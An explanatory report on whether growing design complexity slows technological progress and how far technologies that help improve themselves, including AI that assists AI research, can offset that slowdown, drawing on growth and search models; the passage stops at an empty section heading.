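# Technologies that accelerate their own improvement and the slowing of progress in complex fields

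## The question and the terms it needs

Each generation of computer chips is harder to design than the last, and engineers design it on computers built from the previous generation. Chip makers have long doubled the density of components on a chip about every two years, a pattern called Moore's Law. The economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that a doubling had come to take more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Better computers also help those researchers, though the benefit is harder to measure. No team could place billions of transistors by hand, and the software that places them needs fast computers.

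Other technologies share the pattern. Machine tools cut the parts for better machine tools. Compilers, the programs that turn human-written code into machine instructions, translate the next version of themselves. AI systems write much of the software that companies use to build new AI systems. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), the company's Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of the code it added to its codebase as of May 2026.

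This raises two questions. Does growing complexity slow a technology's progress, and if so, under what conditions? How far can a technology's help in its own development offset the slowdown?

### What "slower" can mean

"Complexity slows progress" can mean that complex technologies improve more slowly than simple ones, or that a single technology improves more slowly as it becomes more complex. Neither claim implies the other. If the cost of a simple product fell by 20 percent a year and the cost of a complex one by 3 percent, and both rates held steady for fifty years, the complex product would improve more slowly, but neither product's improvement would slow over time. If instead the costs of ten products of very different complexity all fell by 20 percent a year at first, and that rate dropped to 3 percent for all of them in step, every product's improvement would slow, but the complex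 products would improve as fast as the simple ones.

*Design complexity* here means the number of other parts that a change to one part affects, measured at the parts that limit the whole design. A lamp's bulb can be swapped without changing anything else, but making a wire in a processor thinner may require attention to its signal delay, its heat and the parts next to it. A wall of a million identical bricks has very little design complexity, so the number of parts alone is a poor guide.

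Anyone who claims that progress is slowing also has to specify whether they mean progress per year or per unit of effort. Chip density kept doubling while the number of researchers rose, so progress held up per year but fell steeply per researcher. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) argues more generally that progress per year can accelerate even while each improvement takes more work, because more people work in parallel and can avoid repeating one another's work by sharing methods and results.

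### Degrees of self-assistance

*Self-assistance* means using a technology to improve that same technology, whether people still do most of the work or none of it. How much it helps depends on how the help changes over time. Suppose the next version of a product takes 100 person-months to design and each later version is 10 percent harder, so the three after it take 110, 121 and 133 person-months.

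A tool may save its makers labour only once. If the current version takes over a fifth of the design work and no later version takes over a larger share, the designers' work falls from 100 person-months to 80, then rises to 88, 97 and 106 over the next three versions. The final figure is lower than the 133 person-months they would have needed without the tool, but higher than the 100 they started with.

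Help that grows with each version can reverse the slowdown. If the work needed would otherwise grow by 10 percent a version, and each version makes its designers 15 percent faster than its predecessor did, the work per version shrinks by about 4 percent each time (1.10 divided by 1.15), for as long as both percentages hold. If the gain in speed is only 5 percent, the work still grows by almost 5 percent a version, and self-assistance reduces the slowdown without stopping it.

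In the extreme case, the tool does all the work of improving itself, so a shortage of people no longer causes delays. Each version will still take longer than the last if the difficulty of improvement grows by a larger percentage than the tool's speed.

Economists make a similar distinction for whole economies. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) contrast the light bulb with the compound microscope. The bulb raised productivity as workplaces adopted it. Once they all had it, the gain remained but growth returned to its old rate. The microscope made research cheaper, and they credit such "inventions of methods of invention" with a sustained increase in growth. The arithmetic above suggests that the increase lasts only if the tools keep improving, because a research tool that never improves cuts the cost of research once, and rising difficulty eventually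 cancels the saving.

Whether the help grows also depends on what the tool improves. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) observes that AI agents already speed up pieces of AI development, such as training code, but that the research process that produces those pieces is no more efficient than before. The two are not completely separate, since faster training code also makes the next experiment quicker to run.

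### Measuring progress and effort

A *performance curve* plots a technology's cost or performance against time, cumulative production or the number of attempts at improvement. Two shapes are common. In exponential improvement, cost falls by the same percentage every year. In power-law improvement, it falls by the same percentage with every doubling of the quantity on the horizontal axis. The table compares the two for a factory that makes the same number of units each year, with a starting cost of 100 and a 20 percent drop per year or per doubling.

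| Year | Exponential: 20 percent lower every year | Power law: 20 percent lower with each doubling of cumulative production |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 80 | 80 |
| 4 | 51 | 64 |
| 8 | 21 | 51 |
| 16 | 3.5 | 41 |

The curves match for two years and then diverge, because each doubling of cumulative production takes the factory twice as long as the one before. If the factory expanded fast enough to double cumulative production every year, the two columns would be identical. The same technology can therefore follow a power law when plotted against production and an exponential when plotted against time, if production grows exponentially.

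*Research effort* combines all the inputs used to improve a technology (people, equipment, computing) into one quantity. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate its growth by weighting the growth of each input by its share of spending. If a laboratory spends a third of its budget on staff and two thirds on computing, then expanding staff by 30 percent and computing by 90 percent raises its research effort by 70 percent.

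*Research productivity* is the growth rate of a technology's performance divided by the research effort spent on it. If ten researchers raise performance by 20 percent a year, research productivity is 2 percent per researcher. If the same growth later takes forty researchers, research productivity has fallen to half a percent per researcher. For chip density, it has fallen to less than an eighteenth of its level in the early 1970s.

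Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on an earlier version of the study, objected to measuring progress in percentages and called it odd to treat exponential growth as the baseline. It calculated that after 25 doublings, chips were some 32 million times as dense as at the start, and the next doubling would add as much density as all the earlier ones together. It put the increase in researchers at 25-fold, so each would be adding over a million times as much density as a researcher in 1970. This is a fair objection to the word "harder", but questions about acceleration concern growth rates, which are naturally measured in percentages.

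An *elasticity* is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 percent and the others stay fixed. If 1 percent more researchers produce 0.5 percent more new designs a year, the elasticity is 0.5, and doubling the number of researchers raises the number of new designs a year by about 41 percent.

When progress is steady, *returns to research* are the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. Research productivity, which is easy to confuse with returns, is the technology's growth rate divided by the amount of research effort. If a technology improves by 14 percent a year while research effort grows by 7 percent a year, its returns to research stay at 2. Its research productivity halves every ten years, because effort doubles while the technology's growth rate stays the same. Falling research productivity therefore doesn't by itself show that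 returns are getting worse, but it does mean that effort must keep growing to sustain this pace of progress.

### Terms from AI

A current AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from billions of numerical settings. In a process called training, a computer adjusts these settings automatically using large amounts of data. *Compute* is the computing power used to train models, run them, or do research experiments. Experiments use more of it than an outsider might expect. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into the final training runs of its models.

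Developers also learn to do more with the same compute. *Algorithmic efficiency* is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so a method that needs 300 units of compute is three times as efficient as one that needs 900. As a simple gauge, Cunningham and colleagues report that the time it takes to train a model to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 a year. Other estimates they collect range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, depending on the scale of the model and how much of the development process the estimate covers.

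Capability itself is harder to measure. Researchers test models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, but a benchmark stops distinguishing between good models once they all score near the maximum. On SWE-bench, a model is given a real body of code and a bug report, and must write a fix that passes the project's own tests. Anthropic reports that scores rose from the low single digits to near the maximum in two years. A *capabilities index* addresses this problem by combining many benchmarks into a single score per model. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Anthropic has its own version, AECI. The scale is arbitrary, like a thermometer's, so a score 10 percent higher doesn't mean a model is 10 percent more capable.

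An *AI agent* is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task with many steps, such as writing and running code. It can read and change files, run tests and try again when they fail, whereas a chatbot offers a few lines of code for a programmer to copy. Anthropic describes agents that hand hours of work to other agents. *Uplift* is the factor by which AI assistance multiplies a worker's output or speed, so someone who finishes in five hours what used to take ten has an uplift of 2. A *bottleneck* is an input or step that limits the whole process however much the others improve. In Anthropic's example, human review becomes the bottleneck if agents write code faster than people can review it.

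### Engelbart and Good

The idea of tools that help to improve themselves is about as old as interactive computing. Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, set it out in his 1962 report on augmenting human intellect. The Doug Engelbart Institute's *A Field Guide to 'Augmenting Human Intellect'* traces all his later work to this report. Engelbart wanted to give people who work on complicated problems a computer with a display and study how much more they could then do. He proposed to start with computer programmers, partly because it is easy to tell whether a program works and partly because his own researchers had to write programs. Better programming tools would help them build the next tools, and he planned the research to exploit this positive feedback as much as possible. He treated the size of the gain as a hypothesis and asked for it to be tested. His group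 later deliberately did its own work on the system it was building.

Three years after Engelbart's report, the British mathematician I. J. Good made a much stronger claim in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better ones, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion.'" He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

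The weak step is the last one, because a machine's ability to design a better machine doesn't establish how much better the new one will be or how long the next round will take. Good thought it fairly probable that anyone able to build a machine of ordinary human intelligence could reach ultraintelligence for double the money. This was a guess, and if it is badly wrong, he has no basis for saying that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham and colleagues raise this objection, arguing that an explosion may not follow if new ideas become harder to find or if some part of the loop becomes a bottleneck. The objection doesn't apply to Engelbart's proposal, because he never said how far the feedback would go.

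### The senses of "recursive self-improvement"

The usual name for this in AI is "recursive self-improvement". Cunningham and colleagues credit the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularising the term in the 2000s as an extension of Good's argument, and rightly complain that people have used it inconsistently since. In May 2026 Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) applied it to AI that merely helps speed up AI research. A month later Anthropic used it for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and said that this had not happened yet. A reader could therefore get opposite answers from the two about whether recursive self-improvement had begun.

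Definitions of self-improvement differ in what they require, as well as in how much of the work people still do. Yudkowsky's definition, as reported in *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), requires a system to expand its capacity to improve, not just get better at its ordinary tasks. *From Grind to Grasp* requires a sequence of systems, each of which helps to produce a successor that can make comparable further improvements with less work. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, found the label "self-improvement" used more loosely, for everything from a chatbot that revises its own answer to systems that conduct AI research by themselves.

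Even the word "self" in "self-improvement" is misleading. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) counts better chip designs and manufacturing processes among the improvements, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) stresses that the loop can involve people, many AI agents and computing infrastructure, without any program rewriting itself.

In this report, *self-assistance* covers any degree of help a technology gives in improving itself, and full automation is named explicitly where it is meant. In a *feedback loop*, a technology's output becomes an input to its further improvement. Nearly every technology is part of one. *Self-sustaining acceleration* is more demanding, because it requires the growth rate to keep rising while outside inputs, such as staff and computing power, stay fixed. Cunningham and colleagues also prefer this term, and derive the exact condition for it from the elasticities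 around each loop.

The clause about outside inputs matters in practice because those inputs have been growing quickly in AI. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and the stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold a year. Growth like this could speed up progress for years with hardly any help from the AI systems themselves.

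## Theory: why a design with many interacting parts improves slowly

More staff and computers allow more attempts at improving a technology, but how much each attempt achieves depends partly on the technology's design. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, modeled this dependence by assuming that cost falls through blind trial and error. Real engineers don't search blindly, which greatly affects how far the result can be trusted. But the blind case is simple enough to solve on paper and shows where the slowdown comes from.

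### One part, improved at random

The model builds on *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function* (1986), in which Muth explained falling factory costs as the result of a random search through a fixed set of possible methods. Suppose a product has a single part that initially costs 1 to make. Each attempt at improvement produces a new method whose cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The maker adopts the new method only if it is cheaper than the current one.

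The chance of success then equals the current cost. At a cost of 0.5, half of all attempts lower the cost, and at 0.01 only one in a hundred does. Each success halves the current cost on average, so as the cost falls, successes become rarer but stay the same size in percentage terms. The average cost after t attempts is 1/(1 + t), which is a tenth after 9 attempts and a hundredth after 99. In the long run, each doubling of attempts halves the average cost, which makes the relationship a power law.

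Muth's theory also accounts for a slow start, irregular progress and an eventual halt, which comes when the best of a fixed set of methods has been found. McNerney and colleagues assume that a cheaper method always exists, so in their version progress slows but never stops.

They also relax the assumption that all costs are equally likely. In their model, the chance of finding a cost below c is proportional to c^γ when c is small. The exponent γ (gamma) measures how hard a part is to improve. With γ = 1, the odds are the same as in the example above. With γ = 2, a part whose cost has fallen to 0.1 improves on one attempt in a hundred instead of one in ten.

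### Parts that disturb one another

In *The Production Recipes Approach to Modeling Technological Innovation* (1998), Auerswald, Kauffman and colleagues extended the search to products with many parts. They treated production as a recipe, a complete description of the engineering process, in which changing one step can alter the cost of others. They chose parameter values that made their simulated costs match real cost records, but this is fairly weak evidence because the model had six parameters. McNerney and colleagues simplified the model by taking four of the parameters to limiting values, and could then derive the curve mathematically.

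They represent the connections between parts with a *design structure matrix*, a grid that engineers already use to plan complicated products. It has one row and one column per part, and a mark wherever a change to the column's part affects the row's part. In the simplest version of the model, a change to any part affects d parts, namely itself and d − 1 others. An attempt at improvement has four steps:

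1. Pick a part at random.
2. Look up the d parts that a change to it affects.
3. Draw new costs at random for all of them.
4. Keep the new costs if their sum is lower than before, and otherwise discard them all.

A larger d makes success less likely because more draws have to be low at once. If γ = 1 and every part's cost has already fallen to a tenth of its maximum, an attempt succeeds one time in 10 when d is 1, one in 50 when d is 2, one in 222 when d is 3, and about one in 3.6 million when d is 10.

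The odds also worsen faster as costs fall. Halving every cost makes success twice as rare for d = 1, eight times as rare for d = 3 and 1,024 times as rare for d = 10. In general the factor is 2^(γd), and from this relationship McNerney and colleagues derive their main result for the long run:

cost ∝ t^(−1/(γd))

The table applies this formula with γ = 1.

| Parts affected by each change (d) | Increase in total attempts that halves the cost | Cost after a hundredfold increase in attempts |
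|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2-fold | 1 percent of its earlier level |
| 3 | 8-fold | 22 percent |
| 10 | 1,024-fold | 63 percent |

When γd is 3, cost falls by about 20 percent with each doubling of attempts, which is typical of studies that plot cost against cumulative production. The agreement is encouraging, but γ is free to vary, so many values of d could produce it.

The exponent doesn't depend on the total number of parts, n. In a product with thirty parts, each part gets a third as many attempts as in a product with ten, so the larger product needs three times as many attempts to reach the same percentage of its original cost. That factor stays at three however far the cost falls. More parts therefore delay progress without changing its long-run rate, which depends on the number of connections per part.

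### Progress per year

Progress per year depends on how fast attempts accumulate. If the total number of attempts doubles every two years, the model, again with γ = 1, implies that cost halves every two years for d = 1, every six years for d = 3 and every twenty years for d = 10. In each case cost falls at a constant yearly rate proportional to 1/d, so technologies with more connections improve more slowly, but their progress does not slow over time.

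A single technology does slow down if its own d rises. Going from 3 to 4 lengthens the halving time from six years to eight. Keeping it at six would require attempts to double every eighteen months instead of every two years, a growth rate one third higher. This faster growth would have to continue for as long as the old rate of progress was maintained, so a one-off expansion of the research staff wouldn't be enough.

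If the number of attempts is proportional to research effort, returns to research equal 1/(γd), or one third when γ is 1 and d is 3. Research productivity falls for any value of d, even in Muth's single-part case. The fall that Bloom and colleagues found for chips is therefore not by itself evidence that chip designs have become more interconnected.

### Bottlenecks and sudden steps

In real designs, some parts affect far more of the whole than others, as an engine does compared with a door handle. Even the part with the most connections can become cheaper through changes made elsewhere, so it does not necessarily limit how fast the whole design improves. Suppose a change to part A affects ten parts, while a change to part B affects only B and A. Work on B can then lower A's cost. This requires only two costs to come out low together, so A's own ten connections hardly slow its improvement.

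McNerney and colleagues therefore look at every part whose changes affect a given part, including the part itself, and take the smallest d among them. The design complexity, d*, is the largest of these minimums across the whole product:

d* = max over parts i of (min of d_j over the parts j that affect i)

This d* replaces d in the formula for cost. In the example, A's minimum is 2. If B didn't exist and every other change that reached A affected at least ten parts, A's minimum would be 10, and the whole product would eventually improve as slowly as if every change affected ten parts.

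The slowest part takes time to have this effect. Suppose seven parts start with equal costs. Six have a minimum of 2, and the seventh has a minimum of 4. If we ignore differences in how soon each part starts to improve, a ten-thousandfold increase in attempts cuts the six to 1 percent of their starting cost and the seventh to 10 percent. The seventh then makes up more than 60 percent of the total. After another ten-thousandfold increase, it makes up about 94 percent.

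By then, improvements to the other six parts save almost nothing. The total barely moves until an attempt on the slow part succeeds, then drops sharply. McNerney and colleagues simulated seven-part designs and found this staircase pattern when a single part had the highest minimum. When four parts shared the highest minimum, their fluctuations averaged out and the total fell fairly smoothly. After a large improvement in the slowest part, the next-slowest part limits progress for a while.

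A technology with one dominant bottleneck can go years without visible progress and then improve suddenly, even though the search has not changed. Short records can therefore be misleading, because neither the flat stretch nor the jump is good evidence of the long-run rate of improvement.

### Modular design

If connections between parts slow progress, engineers can try to remove them. Simon (1962) made a related argument in *The Architecture of Complexity* with a parable about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora. Each builds watches of 1,000 parts, and telephone calls keep interrupting them. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls apart and he has to start again. Hora first builds stable units of ten parts, then joins ten of those into a larger unit, and ten of the larger units into a watch, for a total of 111 subassemblies (University of Colorado notes on *The Architecture of Complexity*).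 When Hora is interrupted, he loses only the unit he is working on.

If there is a 1 percent chance that the telephone rings each time a watchmaker adds a part, Tempus finishes about one watch in 23,000 starts, while Hora finishes nine out of ten of his small units at the first try. Simon called a system "nearly decomposable" if the interactions between its subsystems are weak but not negligible. His parable is about whether anyone can assemble a complex thing at all, and McNerney and colleagues' model extends the point to how fast people can improve it afterwards.

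In that model, a modular redesign helps by lowering d*. With γ = 1, cutting d* from 10 to 3 means the next halving of cost takes an 8-fold rather than a 1,024-fold increase in attempts. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) gives the example of car makers who replaced the carburettor with electronic fuel injection as the standard component. The economist Koen Frenken told MIT News that firms should spend research money on simplifying existing technologies as well as inventing new ones, because people would then learn faster how to improve them.

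The part with the highest minimum sets d*, so removing connections elsewhere does not change the long-run rate of progress. d* cannot fall below 1, because every part affects at least itself. Reducing d* from 3 to 1 triples the yearly rate, and separating the parts further cannot raise it.

Physics can limit how far engineers can divide a design into modules. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (Basnet and Magee, 2016) draws on work by the engineer Daniel Whitney, who argued that machines that carry power are harder to divide into modules than chips that process information. The sending and receiving parts must match electrically to transfer as much power as possible, so an engineer can't choose one without considering the other. Limits on size and weight force some parts to do several jobs. Side effects such as waste heat also link parts that have no intended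 connection, and in some systems engineers spend a large share of the design effort managing these effects.

Modules can also increase the number of technologies inventors can make, a benefit the cost model leaves out. *The mathematical structure of innovation* (2019) examines what happens when inventors treat a useful pair of components as one new component, and repeat this twenty times. Across three fields, this raised the number of possible products by a factor of 2 to 28, though many of them could be worthless.

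### What changes when the search isn't blind

This model's results depend heavily on the assumption of blind search. Simon's example of a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings, shows how much. A burglar who has to get all ten right before learning anything needs about 5 × 10^19 tries on average. If the dials are faulty and each clicks at its correct setting, the burglar can find the settings one at a time, which takes about 50 tries per dial, or 500 altogether.

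Engineers get similar feedback from tests that show which of the affected parts improved and which got worse. They can then keep the good changes and rework the bad ones, instead of discarding everything as in step 4 of the model. Good measurement can therefore reduce the slowdown caused by complexity even when the design stays the same.

Engineers also start from what already works. McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that a designer who draws on science and past designs should do better than chance, and that making each attempt a variation on the current design could alter their predictions. For example, if each attempt changes the current cost of a single part by a random amount between −10 and +10 percent, half of all attempts succeed, however low the cost has already fallen. Its cost then halves about every 27 attempts, and progress no longer slows. That is surely too optimistic, since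 small improvements to a mature design eventually run out, but it shows that the power law depends on how people search as well as on how the parts interact.

Progress in chips suggests that blind search describes at least some technologies poorly. The formula applies to any quantity that adds up across parts, such as the area of a circuit. Even with no interactions and γ = 1, the 32-million-fold rise in chip density that Equitable Growth counted would require 32 million times as many attempts. Even over several decades, 25 times as many researchers couldn't have made that many attempts at the original pace per person. Each researcher must have made vastly more attempts, or chosen them much better, or new science must have kept changing what there was to find. A γ far below 1 would also fit the numbers, which is a weakness of the model because nobody has a good way to measure γ separately.

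Measuring d* is also difficult, because an engineer who lists a car's "electrical system" as one part will get a different value from one who lists every wire. Companies don't record their attempts at improvement either, so researchers have to use production, spending or time instead. Jessika Trancik, one of the model's creators, told MIT News that the method was most useful for comparing technologies with similar components but different design complexity, such as rival types of solar cell. *Dependence of technological improvement on artifact interactions* (2016) uses patents to test the prediction more broadly.

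The model also keeps the network of connections fixed. That suits Wright's 1936 study of the falling cost of building particular aircraft designs, which brought performance curves into manufacturing. It suits chips less well, since each generation is a new design. To allow for redesign, McNerney and colleagues suggest measuring d* for successive versions of a product and checking whether progress slows when d* rises. This would help show whether a technology improves more slowly as it becomes more complex. The model alone can't settle that, because it doesn't predict whether d* will rise.

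In Evenson and Kislev's *A Stochastic Model of Applied Research* (1976), applied research is a search through a given range of possibilities, and basic research shifts that range. If both continue at a constant level, the growth of basic knowledge determines how fast technology improves in the long run, while applied research determines how far the technology in use lags behind that knowledge.

Basnet and Magee add a pool of ideas that grows as inventors combine them. Inventors combine existing ideas in pairs, each pairing succeeds with some probability, and successful combinations join the pool. If every idea takes part in one pairing per period and a quarter of the pairings succeed, the pool grows by 12.5 percent per period. Science also adds new basic ideas from time to time. Basnet and Magee keep the factor 1/d from McNerney and colleagues, so a technology with more interactions still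 improves more slowly. But performance rises exponentially over time in their model, and they don't need to assume that production grows.

However, the model leaves out the time inventors need to try each pairing, and the number of pairings per period grows with the pool. If a fixed staff could try only a fixed number each year, the pool would grow by the same amount every year instead of the same percentage, and progress would slow.

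Better tools can ease that limit. In McNerney and colleagues' model, a simulator that lets the same staff try ten times as many designs eventually cuts cost to 46 percent of what it would otherwise have been if d is 3, but only to 79 percent if d is 10 (with γ = 1 in both cases). After that, cost falls at its old yearly rate, as it would after any one-time increase in attempts. To raise that rate by a given amount, attempts per person must keep growing, and they must grow faster the more the parts interact. Chip designers might achieve such growth, since each generation of chips can run more simulations of the next. But McNerney and colleagues take the number of attempts as given, so their model can't be used to tell whether this feedback would outpace the rising difficulty of finding improvements.

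## Theory: when a technology that helps improve itself keeps accelerating

Economists usually start from an equation in Charles Jones's *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995) when they study whether a technology's help in its own development can outpace the rising difficulty of improving it. Cunningham and colleagues apply the equation to AI, using the variable A for algorithmic efficiency, but A can stand for the performance of any technology.

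### The Jones equation

Leaving out a constant, the equation is:

improvement in A per year = L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is research effort. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort adds. It is usually below 1 because people who work at the same time duplicate one another's work. With λ = 0.6, doubling research effort speeds up improvement by 52 percent. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly improvements get harder as A rises. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

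growth rate of A = L^λ × A^(−β)

If effort stays fixed and β is positive, growth slows as the technology improves. With β = 0.5, each doubling of A takes 1.41 times as long as the one before. With fixed effort, growth would be steady and exponential if β were zero, and would accelerate if β were negative. Cunningham and colleagues report that β is well above zero in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

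Growth can still hold steady if effort keeps growing. A then grows at λ/β times the growth rate of effort, so λ/β equals the returns to research. For example, with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, effort that grows by 10 percent a year sustains growth in A of 12 percent a year.

If attempts are proportional to effort, the blind-search model from the previous section is the special case where λ = 1 and β = γd. With γ = 1, a design in which each change affects three parts has a β of 3. For such a technology's contribution to its own improvement to make progress accelerate, each doubling of its performance would have to raise the number of attempts per year more than eightfold.

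### When the technology supplies the effort

Suppose now that research effort depends on the technology itself, so that L is proportional to A^s. If s = 1, doubling A doubles research effort. If s = 0.5, it raises effort by 41 percent. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(sλ−β), which rises with A only if

sλ > β

Each improvement speeds up progress by adding research effort, but it also makes the next improvement harder to find. The condition compares these two effects. The table shows what happens with λ = 0.6 if the first doubling takes one year.

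| Help from the technology | β = 0.5: each doubling takes | β = 0.5: ten doublings take | β = 0.8: each doubling takes | β = 0.8: ten doublings take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (s = 0) | 1.41 times as long as the last | 75 years | 1.74 times as long as the last | 344 years |
| Partial (s = 0.5) | 1.15 times | 20 years | 1.41 times | 75 years |
| Proportional (s = 1) | 0.93 times | 7.5 years | 1.15 times | 20 years |

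Only one of these six cases accelerates, but a technology that helps improve itself can greatly reduce the time needed for further improvements even without self-sustaining acceleration. With β = 0.8, proportional help cuts the time for ten doublings from 344 years to 20, even though progress slows throughout.

Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the simplest model of AI that improves itself, which corresponds to the case s = 1. In this model, AI does all the research, and an algorithm that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. The condition then reduces to λ/β > 1. In principle, anyone can test this by checking whether algorithms have historically improved faster than the research effort behind them has grown.

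Full automation isn't enough to keep progress accelerating if β is 0.8, as the bottom row of the table shows. Full automation also may not raise s to 1. A laboratory might spend a third of its budget on staff and two thirds on computing. If AI replaces all the staff, doubling the number of AI researchers without adding computers for experiments raises research effort by only about 26 percent. That makes s roughly one third, so returns to research would have to exceed 3.

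Full automation is also not always necessary. If λ is 0.6 and β is only 0.2, an s of 0.5 is enough, and people could still be doing much of the work. The value of s can also exceed 1 if an improvement makes AI researchers both cheaper to run and better at research.

A one-off speed-up, by contrast, raises growth only temporarily. If a tool that never improves doubles research effort, the growth rate rises by 52 percent with λ = 0.6. With β = 0.5, it is back at its old level by the time A has risen 2.3-fold. The technology still stays ahead of where it would otherwise have been, eventually by a factor of 2.3.

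### Adding up several loops

AI affects its own development through more than one route. Cunningham and colleagues draw each route as a chain of arrows and label every arrow with an elasticity. They multiply the elasticities along a loop to find its strength, then add the strengths of all the loops that lead from a technology back to its own improvement. If the total exceeds one, the technology's progress accelerates in a self-sustaining way.

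Their baseline model has two loops. The first is the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones, with strength 1 − β. The second runs through AI capability. If a 1 percent rise in algorithmic efficiency raises capability by 2 percent, and each 1 percent rise in capability speeds up improvement by 0.3 percent, the second loop's strength is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. With β = 0.5 the total is 1.1 and growth accelerates, while with β = 0.8 it is 0.8 and growth slows. These are the two cases in the bottom row of the table, because 1 − β + sλ > 1 is the same condition as sλ > β.

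*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) derives a closely related threshold for a ratio that resembles the reproduction number of an epidemic. The ratio is the strength of the feedback divided by the rate at which research gets harder, or sλ/β in the notation used here. It is 1.2 in the first example and 0.75 in the second. If it exceeds one, a small gain in capability leads to a larger gain in the next round of development.

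Burtsev also counts only the part of the feedback that remains after the whole development process, so a bottleneck in human review lowers the ratio. A laboratory could raise the ratio again by improving its testing, without making its AI more capable or removing people from the work.

He adds a delay between an improvement and the faster research it produces. If each round takes half a year and the ratio is 1.2, a small gain can grow by at most a factor of 1.2 every half-year, however much staff and computing power the laboratory adds. Only a shorter cycle or stronger feedback would raise that limit.

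The start of an acceleration would be hard to detect. In the example with β = 0.5, the second doubling takes about eleven months instead of twelve, a difference that ordinary variation in research could easily hide. Fast progress isn't good evidence of an acceleration, since growing staff and compute can also produce it.

### Acceleration without limit

If each doubling took 7 percent less time than the last, infinitely many doublings would fit into about fifteen years, which is absurd if taken literally. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this kind of growth, in which capability becomes infinite in finite time.

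*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) objects that the time needed to produce a new generation of AI is very unlikely to fall close to zero. Some steps can become extremely short, but each covers only a small part of what makes AI better at research, so speeding one up soon stops helping unless the others improve too. As machines take over research, growth accelerates from the human pace towards the machine pace, then settles into a very fast exponential.

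If no doubling could take less than three months, for instance, the acceleration in the example would end after about twenty doublings and eleven years. By then A would be a million times its starting level and still doubling four times a year. The objection therefore rules out A reaching infinity in a finite time, but it allows enormous change before growth levels off. The same work also points out that the Jones equation sets no maximum for A, so rising difficulty slows growth in the equation without ever stopping it, and any final ceiling must come from something outside the equation.

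### Research tasks that machines can't do

The calculations so far keep s constant, but in practice it would probably fall if AI improved at some research tasks and not at others. Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) models research as a set of tasks, some done by machines and some by people, and averages their speeds in a way that gives the slowest tasks the most weight. Its main example uses the harmonic mean, which gives the overall speed of a process whose steps are done one after another.

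He supposes that machine tasks account for a third of research spending, which is close to the non-labour share in official US figures, and that machines become infinitely good at them. These tasks then no longer hold up research, which speeds it up by a factor of 1.5. The laboratory can also move the third of its budget that went to these tasks to the remaining ones, which speeds research up by another factor of 1.5. The rate of progress therefore rises by a factor of 2.25 at most. If AI can do only half of the machine tasks, because the rest need equipment such as telescopes or centrifuges, the limit is 1.44.

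Machines raise the limit on the speed-up far more by taking over more tasks than by getting better at the ones they already do. If infinitely capable machines also took over a quarter of the tasks people do now, progress could speed up as much as fourfold. If they took over 90 percent, the limit would be 225-fold. For a tenfold speed-up, they would have to take over about half. These figures describe the initial speed-up on a fixed budget, which then fades as progress gets harder, as any one-off gain does.

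In Jones's model, s equals the machines' share of research spending, and a 1 percent gain in machine productivity speeds up research by about s percent. This share shrinks as machines improve, because the laboratory needs to spend less on what they do and more on the slow human tasks. Suppose the share starts at a third, β is 0.2, and machine productivity rises in step with A. Growth accelerates at first, but by the time machines are four times as productive, their share has fallen to 20 percent and the acceleration ends. At a hundredfold improvement, the share is about 5 percent.

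It is less clear how much weight the harmonic mean deserves. Jones cites his study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which covered hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found a value close to the harmonic mean in the median field. But the study measured how research output varied with the people involved, so applying the result to machines is an extrapolation. Jones also observes that computers have sped up statistical calculation by many orders of magnitude without a comparable leap in economics. Although nobody has a good measure of progress in economics, this counts against any view in which one superb input is enough.

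Aghion, Jones and Jones applied similar reasoning to the whole economy in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). In their model, essential tasks that machines can't do hold back growth even as everything else becomes cheap, though automation can still lead to explosive growth under some conditions. Benjamin Jones warns of a "double bottleneck", in which slow tasks limit research within each field, and the fields that advance slowly then limit the economy.

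Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about the pace. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, they find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if tasks are automated fast enough. This is formally compatible with Jones's limits, which apply to a given list of automated tasks and rise as the list gets longer. They and Jones disagree over how soon machines could take over the remaining tasks, such as running physical experiments or choosing which problems to pursue. If that took decades, Jones's limits would be the better guide for most of that time.

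### Growth spurts and scarce inputs

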